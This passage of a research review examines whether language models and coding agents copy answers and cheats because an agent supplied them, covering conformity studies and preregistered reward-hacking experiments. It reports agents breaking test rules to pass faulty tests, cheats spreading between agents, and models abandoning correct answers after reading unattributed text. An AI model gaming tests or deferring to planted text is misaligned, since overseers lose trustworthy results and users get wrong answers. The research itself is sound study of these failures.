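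But the expert may want a chest that needs no amulet. The player would then spend 3 points on watching, learn nothing about the wizards, and still have to explore, for a total of 40. If the probability of this is one-half, a player who watches can expect to spend 36 points, and the model narrowly favors watching. If the probability is two-thirds, the expected total rises to 37.3, and the model favors exploring. The expert knows just as much in both cases, but its knowledge is less likely to be useful in the second.

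Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, tested an earlier version with 206 people, after exclusions, and a single expert. Across 54 versions of the game's maps, the model's predictions correlated with the average amount of watching at 0.83. When the researchers added two wizards to one map, people watched for 7.0 steps on average instead of 2.9. In another game, people stopped watching after about four steps, once they could tell that the expert was going somewhere irrelevant to them.

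The four experiments in the 2026 paper included 298 different people after exclusions. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual watching for the full model and two reduced versions, with a separate figure for each character when there were two to watch.

| Characters to watch | Chests | People | Full model | Without theory of mind | Without weighing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
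| One expert | 1 | 53 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| One expert | 3 | 94 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Two experts | 3 | 78 | 0.90, 0.93 | 0.61, 0.36 | 0.47, 0.27 |
| One expert, one novice | 3 | 73 | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.57, 0.33 | 0.25, 0.23 |

The fit is very close, especially since Ying and colleagues set the model's parameters in advance rather than adjusting them to the data. People still watched somewhat more than the model predicted. They also occasionally watched the second character when the model predicted they wouldn't, perhaps out of curiosity or as a hedge.

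The comparison with the reduced versions is less decisive. The version without theory of mind decides only once, at the start, whether to watch until the character reaches its first wizard. Some of its poor fit may come from being unable to stop early. A simple rule to stop watching once the character is clearly heading for one wizard might have done much better, but it was not among the alternatives.

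### Could simpler learning explain the same choices?

The main objection to accounts based on theory of mind is that people may just learn which cues pay off. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, developed this idea and tested it in six experiments with 1,941 people. In their model, the estimated value of an option is a weighted sum of its features. One feature might be its colour and another the share of other people who chose it:

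Q = w_colour x_colour + w_others x_others

After each choice, the learner changes every weight in proportion to its prediction error:

w ← w + α (R − Q) x

R is the reward, α is the learning rate, and x is the value of that feature for the chosen option. If all the weights start at zero, α is 0.1, and the learner gets a reward of 1 for choosing what 80% of others chose, w_others rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.08. After enough such rewards, the learner will copy the majority even when all the options are new.

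People behaved as the model predicts. In the first experiment, the majority's choice was usually the better one for some participants and the worse one for others. When both groups then chose between two new options, 92% of the first group followed the majority on their first choice, compared with 30% of the second. In another experiment, people learned to follow either others' choices or others' payoffs, depending on which had predicted reward. Simulated learners that started with no preferences also came to copy majorities, successful individuals or older individuals in environments where doing so brought more reward.

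The sixth experiment tested whether social and non-social cues share a learning process. People learned less about a colour when others' choices predicted the reward at the same time, as though the two cues competed. *Capuchin monkeys learn to use information equally well* also favours general-purpose learning. The monkeys learned to repeat rewarded choices and abandon unrewarded ones equally well from a social demonstration and from their own exploration, and a related study found the same in children aged two to five. Neither study is a ghost control, because both compared social demonstration with the learner's own exploration, not with watching a mechanism.

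If this account is right, choosing carefully among agents is not evidence that a learner treats agents differently from non-agents. The learning rule would give a machine's dial the same weight as the majority if the dial predicted reward equally well. Successful copying is not conclusive either, because simulated learners can benefit from copying an expert without inferring anything about its mind.

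Ying and colleagues reply that cues such as success or expertise become unreliable when agents have different goals. Their strongest evidence comes from the experiment with an expert and a novice. Players knew which was which but were not told whether a wizard had handed over an amulet. When there were few wizards and the novice stood near one, people preferred to watch the novice, because its next move would show whether that wizard had an amulet. It would head for the barrier if it had received one and go on to another wizard if it had not. When there were many wizards, one failed visit ruled out very little, and people preferred to watch the expert.

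A fixed rule to watch the expert cannot explain this reversal. Reward learning with simple cues would also struggle, because each player saw only ten maps, all different. It might succeed if the learner already had the right features, such as how many wizards a novice's next move would rule out, but those features would already capture much of what theory of mind provides. Schultner and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not directly cover learning by inference, and suggest combining it with methods that infer others' preferences from their behaviour. Nobody appears to have fitted their model to the treasure hunt.

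A clearer test would be to tell learners that a demonstrator's goal has changed. Learners who copy the demonstrator because of its goal should stop at once, while those who rely on past rewards should continue until copying it has failed a few times.

A learner that infers goals may still copy non-agents. The Rational Mentalizing model treats everything it observes as having a goal and beliefs, so if a motor pulled a marker along a rail to the right wizard, the model would infer that the marker knew where the amulet was.

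### Social and asocial tasks for programs

The learners in these experiments were people, except for the capuchins and the simulated learners. In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) built small grid worlds for testing programs, including reinforcement learners and language models. In a typical task, the learner gets an apple by using the correct one of two objects, such as boxes or levers. A scripted peer can point to the object, name its colour or demonstrate how to use it.

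Many of the tasks also have an asocial version. For the object tasks, this version removes the peer and the wrong object, leaving the learner one object to use. For tasks that need two players, the partner's share of the work is already done. In one two-player task, the partner pushes a marble across the room, and the learner then pushes it into a machine that produces apples. In the asocial version, the marble starts on the learner's side.

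Kovač and colleagues used this pair to test whether a reinforcement learner picks up its partner's role by working alongside it. They trained some learners with the partner and others on the asocial version, then taught both groups the partner's role. Both groups already knew how marbles and machines worked, so any advantage for the first group would have to come from experience with the partner. The first group was instead slightly slower, apparently because it had learned to wait for the partner.

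The reinforcement learners also depended heavily on familiar situations. After training with a pointing peer, they succeeded 95% of the time with familiar objects but only 45% of the time, about chance, when the peer pointed to one of two doors. They already knew how doors worked from practising with a single door. In a separate imitation task, the peer demonstrated how to use an object and then reset it. None of the learners could copy the demonstration with an unfamiliar object. One had mastered the training tasks without using the peer, because it could work out how to use each familiar object by itself.

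The language models, all released in 2023 or earlier, are long out of date. In 75% of 20 trials, GPT-4, the best of them, opened the box whose colour the peer had named. This fell to 55% when its worked examples had involved other objects.

The asocial versions help check whether a learner can do the physical part of a task, but they are not ghost controls, because they leave only one object and so give the learner no choice for a demonstration to influence. A ghost control would keep both objects and an idle peer, and the correct box would open and close by itself. To match the peer's demonstration more closely, a mechanical arm could open the box with the same movements.

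The same world could measure both kinds of selectivity at once. It would need two peers and two arms, with one peer and one arm right 90% of the time during training and the others right 50%. A learner that tracks only reliability would copy the more reliable peer and the more reliable arm equally often, while one that also prefers agents would copy that peer more often.

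## Whether a language model needs a speaker

A language model may get the same answer from a peer's message, a log or database, or an unattributed line of text. The peer corresponds to the agent at the lever, and the other sources correspond to the motor.

Text allows a very close match between conditions with and without an agent. Deleting the name from "Person 1: The answer is B" leaves the assertion intact, whereas hiding a person who slides a door also hides the action. However, it is harder with text to be sure that the agent is gone. A sentence reads as though someone wrote it, and it usually reaches the model inside a user's message, so the model may assume a source that the text doesn't name.

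### One question, read twice

Yibo Hu and Jiaming Qu ran this test in July 2026 for *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. They used six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and seven sets of multiple-choice questions on science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and logic.

In each trial, Hu and Qu asked the model the same multiple-choice question twice. The first time, they recorded the probability it gave to each option letter and took the most probable letter as its answer. They then added that answer to the conversation, inserted six lines asserting the wrong option that the model had rated most probable, and asked again. They took the most probable letter the second time too, instead of sampling, so any change in the answer must have come from the added text.

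Their main measure was harmful revision, the share of initially correct answers that the model changed to a wrong one.

| Text before the second reading | Harmful revision | Difference from no source |
|---|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% | −56.2 points |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% | −46.8 points |
| "The answer is B" six times, no source | 66.5% | – |
| The same line from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% | −9.1 points |
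| Hedged remarks from named people, such as Alice | 66.8% | +0.3 points |
| The same line from six members of a panel of expert professors | 79.4% | +12.9 points |

Harmful revision counts changes to any wrong option, not just the asserted one, so it is not quite a copying rate. But when an answer changed, the probability of the asserted option rose by 79 percentage points on average, which means most of the changes must have been copying.

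The speaker-free floor was therefore 66.5%. Relative to this floor, agent-selectivity was −9.1 points for people with minimal labels and +12.9 points for the expert panel. Compared with a plain request to double-check, the panel's total effect was 69.1 points, of which 56.2 did not require a speaker. The neutral reminders better match the length of the inserted block. With them as the baseline, the total effect was 59.7 points, of which 46.8 did not require a speaker. With either baseline, a benchmark without the speaker-free condition would have overestimated the experts' contribution by a factor of about five.

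The negative score for people depends heavily on which models Hu and Qu tested.

| Model | Harmful revision, no source | Selectivity for numbered people | Selectivity for expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 42.0% | +6.5 | +21.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 68.6% | +9.2 | +29.7 |
| Mistral, 7B | 61.1% | −9.9 | +2.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 62.1% | −19.5 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 73.3% | −12.0 | +15.0 |
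| Qwen2.5, 7B | 91.8% | −30.9 | +3.6 |

Three of the six models are from the Qwen family, and the other three average only about +2, so these results don't show that language models in general prefer text without a speaker. The panel's score is positive for every model, but the word "expert" contributed little to it. On questions where the model started less than 90% confident, that word alone added 1.9 points, and the sentence introducing a panel of professors added another 8.8.

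The floor remained high at 65.9% when the six lines used different wording and 60.7% when they asserted a random wrong option. Harmful revision fell to 15.2% when the lines asserted an option that didn't exist, so the models were not just repeating any letter they saw. When unattributed lines asserted the correct answer, the models corrected 63.1% of their initially wrong answers, compared with 7.6% after a plain request to double-check.

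The effect was smaller in an open-ended version, in which two of the models answered without seeing any options. Harmful revision reached 75.4% after an assertion with no source, but a plain request to double-check produced about 49%. The assertion therefore added 26.5 points, less than half of what it added in the main experiment. The expert panel added another 2.1 points.

### Logs, databases and random strings

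Hu and Qu also put the wrong answer in sources that are not people. Harmful revision was 80.4% when the answer appeared in a retrieved reference, 74.8% on an unknown webpage and 67.7% in a corrupted log. These sources are closer to the hidden motor than an unattributed line is, because they give the text an origin other than a speaker. But their rates differ so much that the selectivity score depends on which source is used for comparison. The expert panel scores +11.7 points against the corrupted log and −1.0 against the retrieved reference.

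A more controlled comparison held six identical assertions fixed and changed only a short clause identifying their source. It used two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and two of the question sets.

| Stated source | Harmful revision |
|---|---|
| None | 97.0% |
| A person | 91.5% |
| A database | 85.3% |
| An expert | 98.7% |
| A retrieved reference | 98.9% |
| An unrelated random string | 52.0% |

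A person had 6.2 points more influence than a database and 39.5 points more than a random string. The second figure is not clear evidence of strong agent-selectivity, because the label "unrelated" means that the text has no bearing on the question. Subiaul and colleagues' pilot script for children had the same flaw. Even so, the models abandoned half of their correct answers after reading text described as random.

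In arithmetic, language models can give more weight to a mechanism than to an agent. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine open models the same wrong value, either as the output of a tool or as a statement from the user. All nine adopted it more often from the tool. Models were also more likely to accept a value from the user when it was introduced with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is", with a median gap of 17.6 points. The user was the speaker in both cases, but in the first was passing on a machine's result.

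Kawada and Kellis describe such changes with an equation that compares the asserted answer v with any other answer y:

log [p(v) / p(y)] = w log [q(v) / q(y)] + φ

Here q is the probability the model assigned to an answer before seeing the assertion, and p is the probability it assigned afterwards. The weight w measures how much of its earlier estimate the model keeps, and φ is the effect of the assertion. A learner that followed Bayes' rule would have a w of 1. The nine models had weights between 0.30 and 0.85 when the value came from a user, and between 0.00 and 0.44 when it came from a tool.

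For the answers that changed in Hu and Qu's experiment, the right option initially had a probability of about 90% and the asserted option about 6%. The logarithm of 0.06/0.90 is −2.71, so a Bayesian learner would change its answer only if φ were above 2.71. If w were 0.4, φ would only have to be above about 1.08.

The value of φ should increase with the source's reliability. Suppose a question has four options and the source, when wrong, is equally likely to pick each of the three wrong ones. If the source is right 80% of the time, φ should be log [0.8 / (0.2/3)] = 2.48, and the learner should keep its answer. If the source is right 90% of the time, φ rises to 3.30 and the learner should switch. The calculation is the same whether the source is a person or a database, but it assumes that the source's errors are unrelated to the learner's. A peer running on the same model would tend to make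 the same mistakes, so its agreement with a tempting wrong answer should be given less weight.

### One line repeated, or several speakers

By Bayes' rule, it also matters how many agents are speaking. If each speaker is right 60% of the time, again with four options, one assertion multiplies the odds of the asserted answer by 0.6/(0.4/3) = 4.5. Six independent speakers who agree multiply the odds by 4.5⁶, or about 8,300, but six copies of one speaker's assertion multiply them by only 4.5.

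Hu and Qu found the reverse when they varied the number of lines, again with two models and two question sets.

| Who asserts the wrong answer | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 6 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the same line repeated) | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| A different named speaker in each line | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

A single unattributed line changed more answers than any number of named speakers. Repeating the line made it less effective, perhaps because many identical lines start to look like something is wrong with the text. Larger groups of named speakers changed more answers, up to a point. But a designer who counts agreeing messages as independent votes could easily count one message several times, and these models did little to prevent that mistake.

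### When the speaker's identity matters

Other studies have found clear effects of who is speaking. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on questions that each model had answered correctly alone. In a fresh conversation, the model saw seven participants give the same wrong answer. It adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no group labels, 17.4% when they were labeled as AI assistants like itself, and 11.8% when they were labeled as people. The increase for AI peers was statistically reliable, but the decrease for human peers was not.

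A meaningless label had a larger effect. When the prompt assigned the model to Group Blue, it adopted Group Blue's wrong answer 16.4% of the time and Group Green's 4.2% of the time. This 12.2-point gap is about twice the gap between AI and human peers, so the models may not have been responding to any real difference between people and machines. Models were also more likely to adopt their own group's wrong answer when one member of the other group gave the right answer. Averaged over three kinds of grouping, the rate rose from 16.7% to 21.4%.

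Most of these effects faded when the models reasoned step by step before answering. The models adopted wrong answers from unlabelled participants 6.7% of the time, down from 13.3%. On average, they adopted wrong answers from their own group 8.1% of the time and from the other group 5.6% of the time, and neither rate differed reliably from the 6.7% for unlabelled participants.

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) compared human experts, friends and other language models as sources of yes-or-no answers. They tested four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, on 300 questions from each of three sets. When nine experts gave a wrong answer to a reading-comprehension question, the models followed them 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% when nine other language models gave the wrong answer. Friends had about the same influence as other models.

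Without advice, the models got 10% to 12% of these questions wrong. Each question had only two possible answers, so they would have matched wrong advice roughly that often without being influenced by it. Advice from other language models therefore raised the rate of matching wrong answers by about 5 percentage points, and advice from experts raised it by about 25. In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. The tested models changed their answers to only 7% of reading-comprehension questions when the human was an expert and 4% when the human was a friend. When they did change an answer, they moved towards the expert 91% of the time but towards the friend only 40% of the time.

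An expert is more reliable as well as human, and Bajaj and Tiganj had no equally reliable machine for comparison. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) comes closer to separating identity from reliability. It tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on medical, legal and investment decisions. For each decision, the model received one private clue and the opinions of one to three human or AI advisers, and the prompt stated how accurate the advisers were. In all three tasks, the models gave human and AI advisers almost exactly the same weight. Identity may therefore matter mainly when a model has to guess how reliable a source is, although the difference from Soffer and colleagues' result could also be due to different models and tasks.

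### Why these results are compatible

The studies measured the effect of identity from different starting points.

| Study | What the baseline contained | What the identity result compares |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Qu | The asserted answer with no speaker | A speaker with no speaker |
| Soffer and colleagues | Seven participants without group labels | Different kinds of agent |
| Bajaj and Tiganj | No answer from anyone | Experts, friends and other models |

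Soffer and colleagues still identified their unlabelled participants as "Participant 1" to "Participant 7", so their 13.3% figure is not a baseline for text without a speaker. A model could readily copy unattributed text and still prefer AI peers to people. In terms of learners A and B in the lever example, Soffer and colleagues and Bajaj and Tiganj studied how models choose among agents, while Hu and Qu studied whether an agent is necessary at all. In both groups of studies, experts had more influence than ordinary people wherever researchers compared the two.

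The overall rates are harder to reconcile. Hu and Qu tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, as did Soffer and colleagues. In Hu and Qu's experiment, the models abandoned 77.8%, 48.5% and 60.9% of their correct answers, respectively, after reading wrong answers from six numbered people. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, none of the three followed seven unlabelled participants more than 16.9% of the time. Model size cannot explain this gap, so it must come from the procedure or the questions.

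Several differences between the studies could have contributed. Hu and Qu showed each model its own earlier answer, six lines that contradicted it, and then the same question again, which may have suggested that the first answer was wrong. Soffer and colleagues asked the question without showing the model an earlier answer of its own. Hu and Qu also used the wrong option that each model was most likely to choose and counted a change to any wrong answer, while Soffer and colleagues counted only the answer that the majority had given. No study has varied these features one at a time, so the 66.5% floor is best treated as specific to the procedure that produced it. Comparing conditions within that procedure is more informative than the number alone.

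*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) similarly separates the causes of a model's revisions after another assistant disagrees with it. With the task evidence held fixed, it distinguishes the changes the model would make anyway, its response to anonymous disagreement, and the added effect of an expert label. Because the anonymous disagreement still comes from another assistant, the design measures the effect of expertise but doesn't test whether the model needs a speaker.

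### Evidence or approval

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for going along with a group. In informational conformity, people treat others' answers as evidence about what is true. In normative conformity, they want the group's acceptance or want to avoid conflict. A model that conforms only for informational reasons could follow people and databases equally, since both can supply evidence. Normative conformity is agent-selective because a database cannot approve or disapprove of anyone.

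Most of the revisions in Hu and Qu's experiment happened without a speaker to please, which favours the informational account. Asking the models for their reasons does not help much. When they had changed a correct answer after reading unattributed lines, they gave reasons based on the content of the question in 95% of their explanations and acknowledged that they had reconsidered in only 1.4%.

The best evidence for normative conformity comes from Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*. They asked six models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.1, to vote on whether a group should display a banana or an apple in a room, a question with no right answer. They gave each model a private preference for one fruit and told it that other members preferred the other. Four of the six models switched to their peers' choice more often when the ballot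 was named than when it was secret. Five of the six switched more often when told that the vote would count in a performance review than when told that it would not.

What the peers knew about the fruit cannot easily explain these differences, because they knew no more when the ballot was named. The results therefore suggest that some models respond to an audience. But the manipulation was a single sentence, and a model with no interest in approval might have learned from its training text that people vote with the group in such situations. Bito and colleagues also ran each prompt 120 times, but for three of the models they used a setting that makes repeated answers nearly identical, so the effective sample for those models is smaller.

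They also compared the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B under the two kinds of influence. Making the ballot public shifted activity in a different direction from telling the model that its peers had inspected the room, at least in roughly the first 25 layers. This is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because the two changes used sentences with different meanings, which early layers would probably reflect anyway. A ghost control would help, in which the prompt keeps the named ballot and performance review but says that a random generator picked the other fruit. If the model still switched, pleasing the generator could not be the reason.

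*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* also reports something like normative conformity when the evidence is very uncertain. In its estimates, a weight of 1 means that a model treats a source exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. In the legal task, where every clue and adviser was right only 55% of the time, models gave their private clue a weight of 0.81 and each adviser about 1.55. This difference in weights has a small effect because a source that is right 55% of the time carries very little information. Starting from even odds, the private clue would raise the model's confidence to about 54%, and an adviser would raise it to about 58%. The experiment did not vary whether anyone would see the decision, so there is no particular reason to attribute the four-point difference to a wish for approval.

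Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether newer models answer differently depending on who will see the answer. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 questions containing a user's false belief. The prompt said either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The false belief changed answers by similar amounts in both conditions, which counts against the idea that models agree with users to please them. However, both prompts also said that the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have removed any incentive to please the user even when the user would see the answer.

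The two kinds of conformity may well coexist. Bito and colleagues gave the models a choice with no correct answer and an explicit social penalty, while Shapira and colleagues asked factual questions and rewarded accuracy. A model could follow social convention in the first case and rely on evidence in the second.

### The untested condition on frontier models

Frontier models also adopt other sources' answers. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled the blank in a sentence 100 times to show which words it used spontaneously. It then chose between words, alone and then after reading that other participants had all picked the one it chose less often.

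With ten participants, the model chose the group's word an average of 49 percentage points more often if it had already used that word often. The increase was 30 points for an unused word close in meaning to the model's favourite, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. Frontier models are therefore most easily moved between answers that are already plausible for them. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call influence towards words the model already uses informational and influence towards unused words closer to normative, but they did not vary the audience. The experiment also attributed every group answer to "participants", so it has no baseline for answers without a speaker.

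Shapira and colleagues gave four models the same false claim from a user, a neutral third party, an expert, an authoritative reference or a lookup tool. Experts, references and tools changed far more answers than users did, and users changed somewhat more than the neutral third party. When the prompt stated how often a source had been right before, the models followed more accurate sources more often. A user who reported the tool's result influenced most of the models nearly as much as the tool itself. These results fit the idea that apparent reliability matters more than whether the source is an agent. But every claim had a source, so the results do not show how the models would treat a claim without one.

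Frontier models differed widely in the same experiments. In a set of questions that included both helpful and misleading assertions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's answer 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) nevertheless argues for testing agreement with users and deference to sources separately, because a model trained to resist its users may still defer to a misleading document.

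Bronder (2026), *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, is a small study but the closest test of speakerless text on a frontier model. Claude Opus 5 had to find the colour code assigned to an invented item, or abstain. It adopted a false code in all 60 trials when the code appeared in a plain text record, and in 57 of 60 when a tool returned it. The record named no speaker, so the model did not need one to adopt the code. But the prompt had told it to inspect the records, and it had no earlier answer to give up, so it was using the only information available, which is quite different from abandoning a correct answer.

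In two earlier runs, Bronder compared a tool's record with a statement the assistant had apparently made earlier in the conversation. The model adopted the false code from the tool in 21 of 48 trials and from the assistant in none of 46. A mechanism again had more influence than an agent, but the prompt had asked the model to retrieve the record and had not mentioned the assistant's statement. In a separate run, the model had an independent checking tool, used it every time, and never adopted a false code.

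No published study appears to have repeated Hu and Qu's speaker-free condition on frontier models, so it is unknown how often these models would give up a correct answer because of an unattributed line, or whether reasoning before answering would lower that rate. The experiment is feasible even where a provider does not reveal option probabilities, because researchers could measure the models' final answers instead, as Hu and Qu suggest.

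Shapira and colleagues' questions would be a good starting point for an experiment. One condition would give the wrong answer with no source, and another would only repeat the question. The remaining conditions would attribute that wrong answer to a person or a program, each with a stated record of being right 50% or 90% of the time. If only reliability matters, a person and a program with the same record should influence the model equally. A difference in their influence would be agent-selectivity that reliability does not explain.

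## Whether coding agents copy cheating because an agent did it

A coding agent that copies a teammate's cheat is breaking a rule, not just making a mistake like a language model that adopts a wrong answer. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School studied this kind of copying in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Most of the experiments showed agents a teammate's cheat and measured how many then cheated. Two also varied where the cheat came from, and one of these included a condition close to a ghost control.

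### The faulty test and the shared record

The programming problems came from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a benchmark whose tests contradict its instructions. In the version Vaid mostly used, one of the visible tests expects a wrong value, so every correct solution fails it. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and invited them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent broke the rule to make the test pass.

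Agents in teams could also open a shared record before submitting. It contained the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, usually with a label. Software labelled the code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The cheating code was therefore written by an agent but approved by software. In several experiments, Vaid planted a real cheater's code in the record and changed one feature at a time.

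To score the submissions, a program first flagged likely cheats. Language models that did not know the experimental condition then read every flagged submission and a random tenth of the rest. The score shows whether an agent cheated, not whether it reused the code it saw. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so "copying" here means adopting the strategy, which is closer to emulation than to imitation.

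Fourteen of the experiments, including both that compared sources, used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and about 80% of the agents ran on it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient of three models.

Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams it cheated 33% of the time in the first round, when the record was still empty. The difference came from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be labelled accepted if it passed the visible tests. Having teammates apparently did not contribute. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams when he removed it.

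### Three comparisons of source

| What changed | Cheated in the first condition | Cheated in the second condition |
|---|---|---|
| No cheat shown, or a working cheat with no source | 4 of 60 (7%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| The agent's own earlier attempt, or a teammate's submission | 72 of 84 (86%) | 84 of 84 (100%) |
| A cheat written by the experimenters, or by an agent | 11 of 84 (13%) | 48 of 84 (57%) |

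Only the first row includes a non-agent source. Showing a working cheat as a code snippet with no author raised cheating by about 13 percentage points. Attributing the snippet to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference, so agent-selectivity was about zero. Wrong answers also had an effect when shown without a speaker.

With 60 agents per condition and a copying rate near 20%, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate preference for teammates. The attribution also both named a teammate and described the work as accepted. The effects of these two changes could have cancelled out, but only if naming a teammate made agents less likely to cheat.

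Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared sources more carefully in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, though they tested wrong answers instead of cheats. A model received enough evidence to answer a question, along with another model's message. The researchers labelled the same message as a teammate's, as the output of an unverified tool, or not at all. On the question set with enough data, the label did not reliably change how often a wrong message displaced a correct answer. For two models, the differences were within 5 points.

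Across five models and five sets of tasks, the message led the receiving model to give up 297 (11%) of the 2,667 correct answers it could reach alone. In 77 of the 82 cases that Gong and colleagues examined, the model switched to the exact wrong answer in the message. Source labels mattered more in Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic problems, but models followed answers labelled as coming from tools more than those labelled as coming from users. Neither study therefore suggests that a model needs to see an agent give an answer in order to copy it.

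The second row of the table compares a teammate with the learner itself. Both are agents, so the 14-point difference measures a preference for another agent's work over the learner's own, not for agents over mechanisms. The two labels may also have implied different things about the task, since an agent that believes its own attempt was already accepted may see less reason to submit it again.

Other work does not show that models generally follow others over themselves. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), models held to a moral position far more often when the prompt presented it as their own past judgement, although the effect was much weaker in newer models. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) distinguishes telling a model "you wrote this" from placing the work in the model's own earlier turn. A preference found with one method may not appear with the other.

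The third row has the largest difference, at 44 points, and is the easiest to misread. It compares cheats written by coding agents with cheats written by the experimenters, who are agents too, so it doesn't show that learners copy agents over non-agents. A learner could tell who had actually written the code only from the code itself. The agent-written cheats may have looked more like something Luna would write, or more like a serious solution. Like a human hand and a moving square, the two kinds of cheats differ in many ways besides their source.

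A cheat's form can change how often models copy it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave models reference solutions from two cheating teammates. One teammate's cheats resembled ordinary supporting code, while the other's looked unrelated to the task. With ten references, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its submissions after seeing the first kind and 18.6% after seeing the second.

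They then passed the less convincing kind of cheat along a chain of agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro. Later agents justified the cheat in comments more often and more persuasively. Another model, Qwen3-235B, cheated 87.1% of the time after seeing ten solutions from the end of the chain, compared with 15.6% after seeing solutions from the original source. The prompt described both sets as a teammate's work, so the source label cannot explain the increase.

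Copying rates in Vaid's experiments also depended heavily on the setting. Agents copied at least 86% of the time in the comparison of teammate with self, but at most 57% of the time in the comparison of authors, even though both comparisons were part of the same experiment. The main article does not explain this gap, so only the two rates within each row can safely be compared.

### Separating the teammate from the approval

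Six of the 17 experiments varied the approval of a teammate's cheat. Combining four conditions from three experiments gives a rough estimate of how much the cheat and the approval each contributed.

| | No information about acceptance | Information about acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| No cheat in view | 4 of 68 (6%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat in view | 54 of 84 (64%) | 81 of 84 (96%) |

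The top right group saw only the sentence about how acceptance worked, while the bottom right group also saw an "accepted" label on the cheat. Seeing the cheat raised cheating by 58 points without information about acceptance and by 52 points with it. That information raised cheating by 38 points when agents saw no cheat and by 32 points when they saw one. These are only estimates, because the groups came from different experiments and the agents in the top right group worked alone. Still, each factor clearly had a large effect without the other.

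In the first experiment with live teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But the agents were not randomly assigned to these groups. Agents were probably more likely to cheat on some problems than others, and teams working on those problems would have had more cheats in their records. A later experiment controlled which records agents saw, and one accepted cheat raised Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The effect was therefore large, but closer to 50 percentage points than 90.

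When Vaid changed only the cheat's approval status, agents were most likely to copy it if it was labelled accepted. Their odds of cheating (the share that cheated divided by the share that did not) were then about 22 times as high as when he labelled the same cheat rejected, reversed its acceptance or left it unlabelled. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled rejected.

Removing parts of the approval had a smaller effect. With full approval, 81 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 74 without the labels and 68 without the sentence about acceptance. In another experiment, adding a line about an audit reversing the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. That line also mentioned a penalty for the teammate, so deterrence may explain part of the drop.

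An AI reviewer that read the code was stricter than the automatic check, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated (34%). This rate is lower than the rate for cheats that the automatic check had supposedly rejected, perhaps because the experiments differed in other ways, but much higher than the 6% among agents with an empty record and no information about acceptance.

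### Permission or method

Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that an accepted cheat acts as permission, because it shows the agent what the system will tolerate. The second is that the teammate's code in the record shows the agent how to pass the faulty test, which every correct solution fails.

The controlled label changes are the best evidence for the permission explanation, because they change the approval but leave the method visible. The sentence about acceptance is also strong evidence, because it increased cheating when the record contained no method. In their written reasoning, agents often cited the earlier acceptance as a reason to copy, but such reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behavior.

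A measurement of Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity gives weaker support. Vaid trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to detect when the model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where working alone scores 0 and explicit permission scores 1, agents scored 0.49 after seeing a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels. The two 95% intervals overlap widely. Most of the change occurred even without a label, so the probe may partly be detecting the presence of a cheat.

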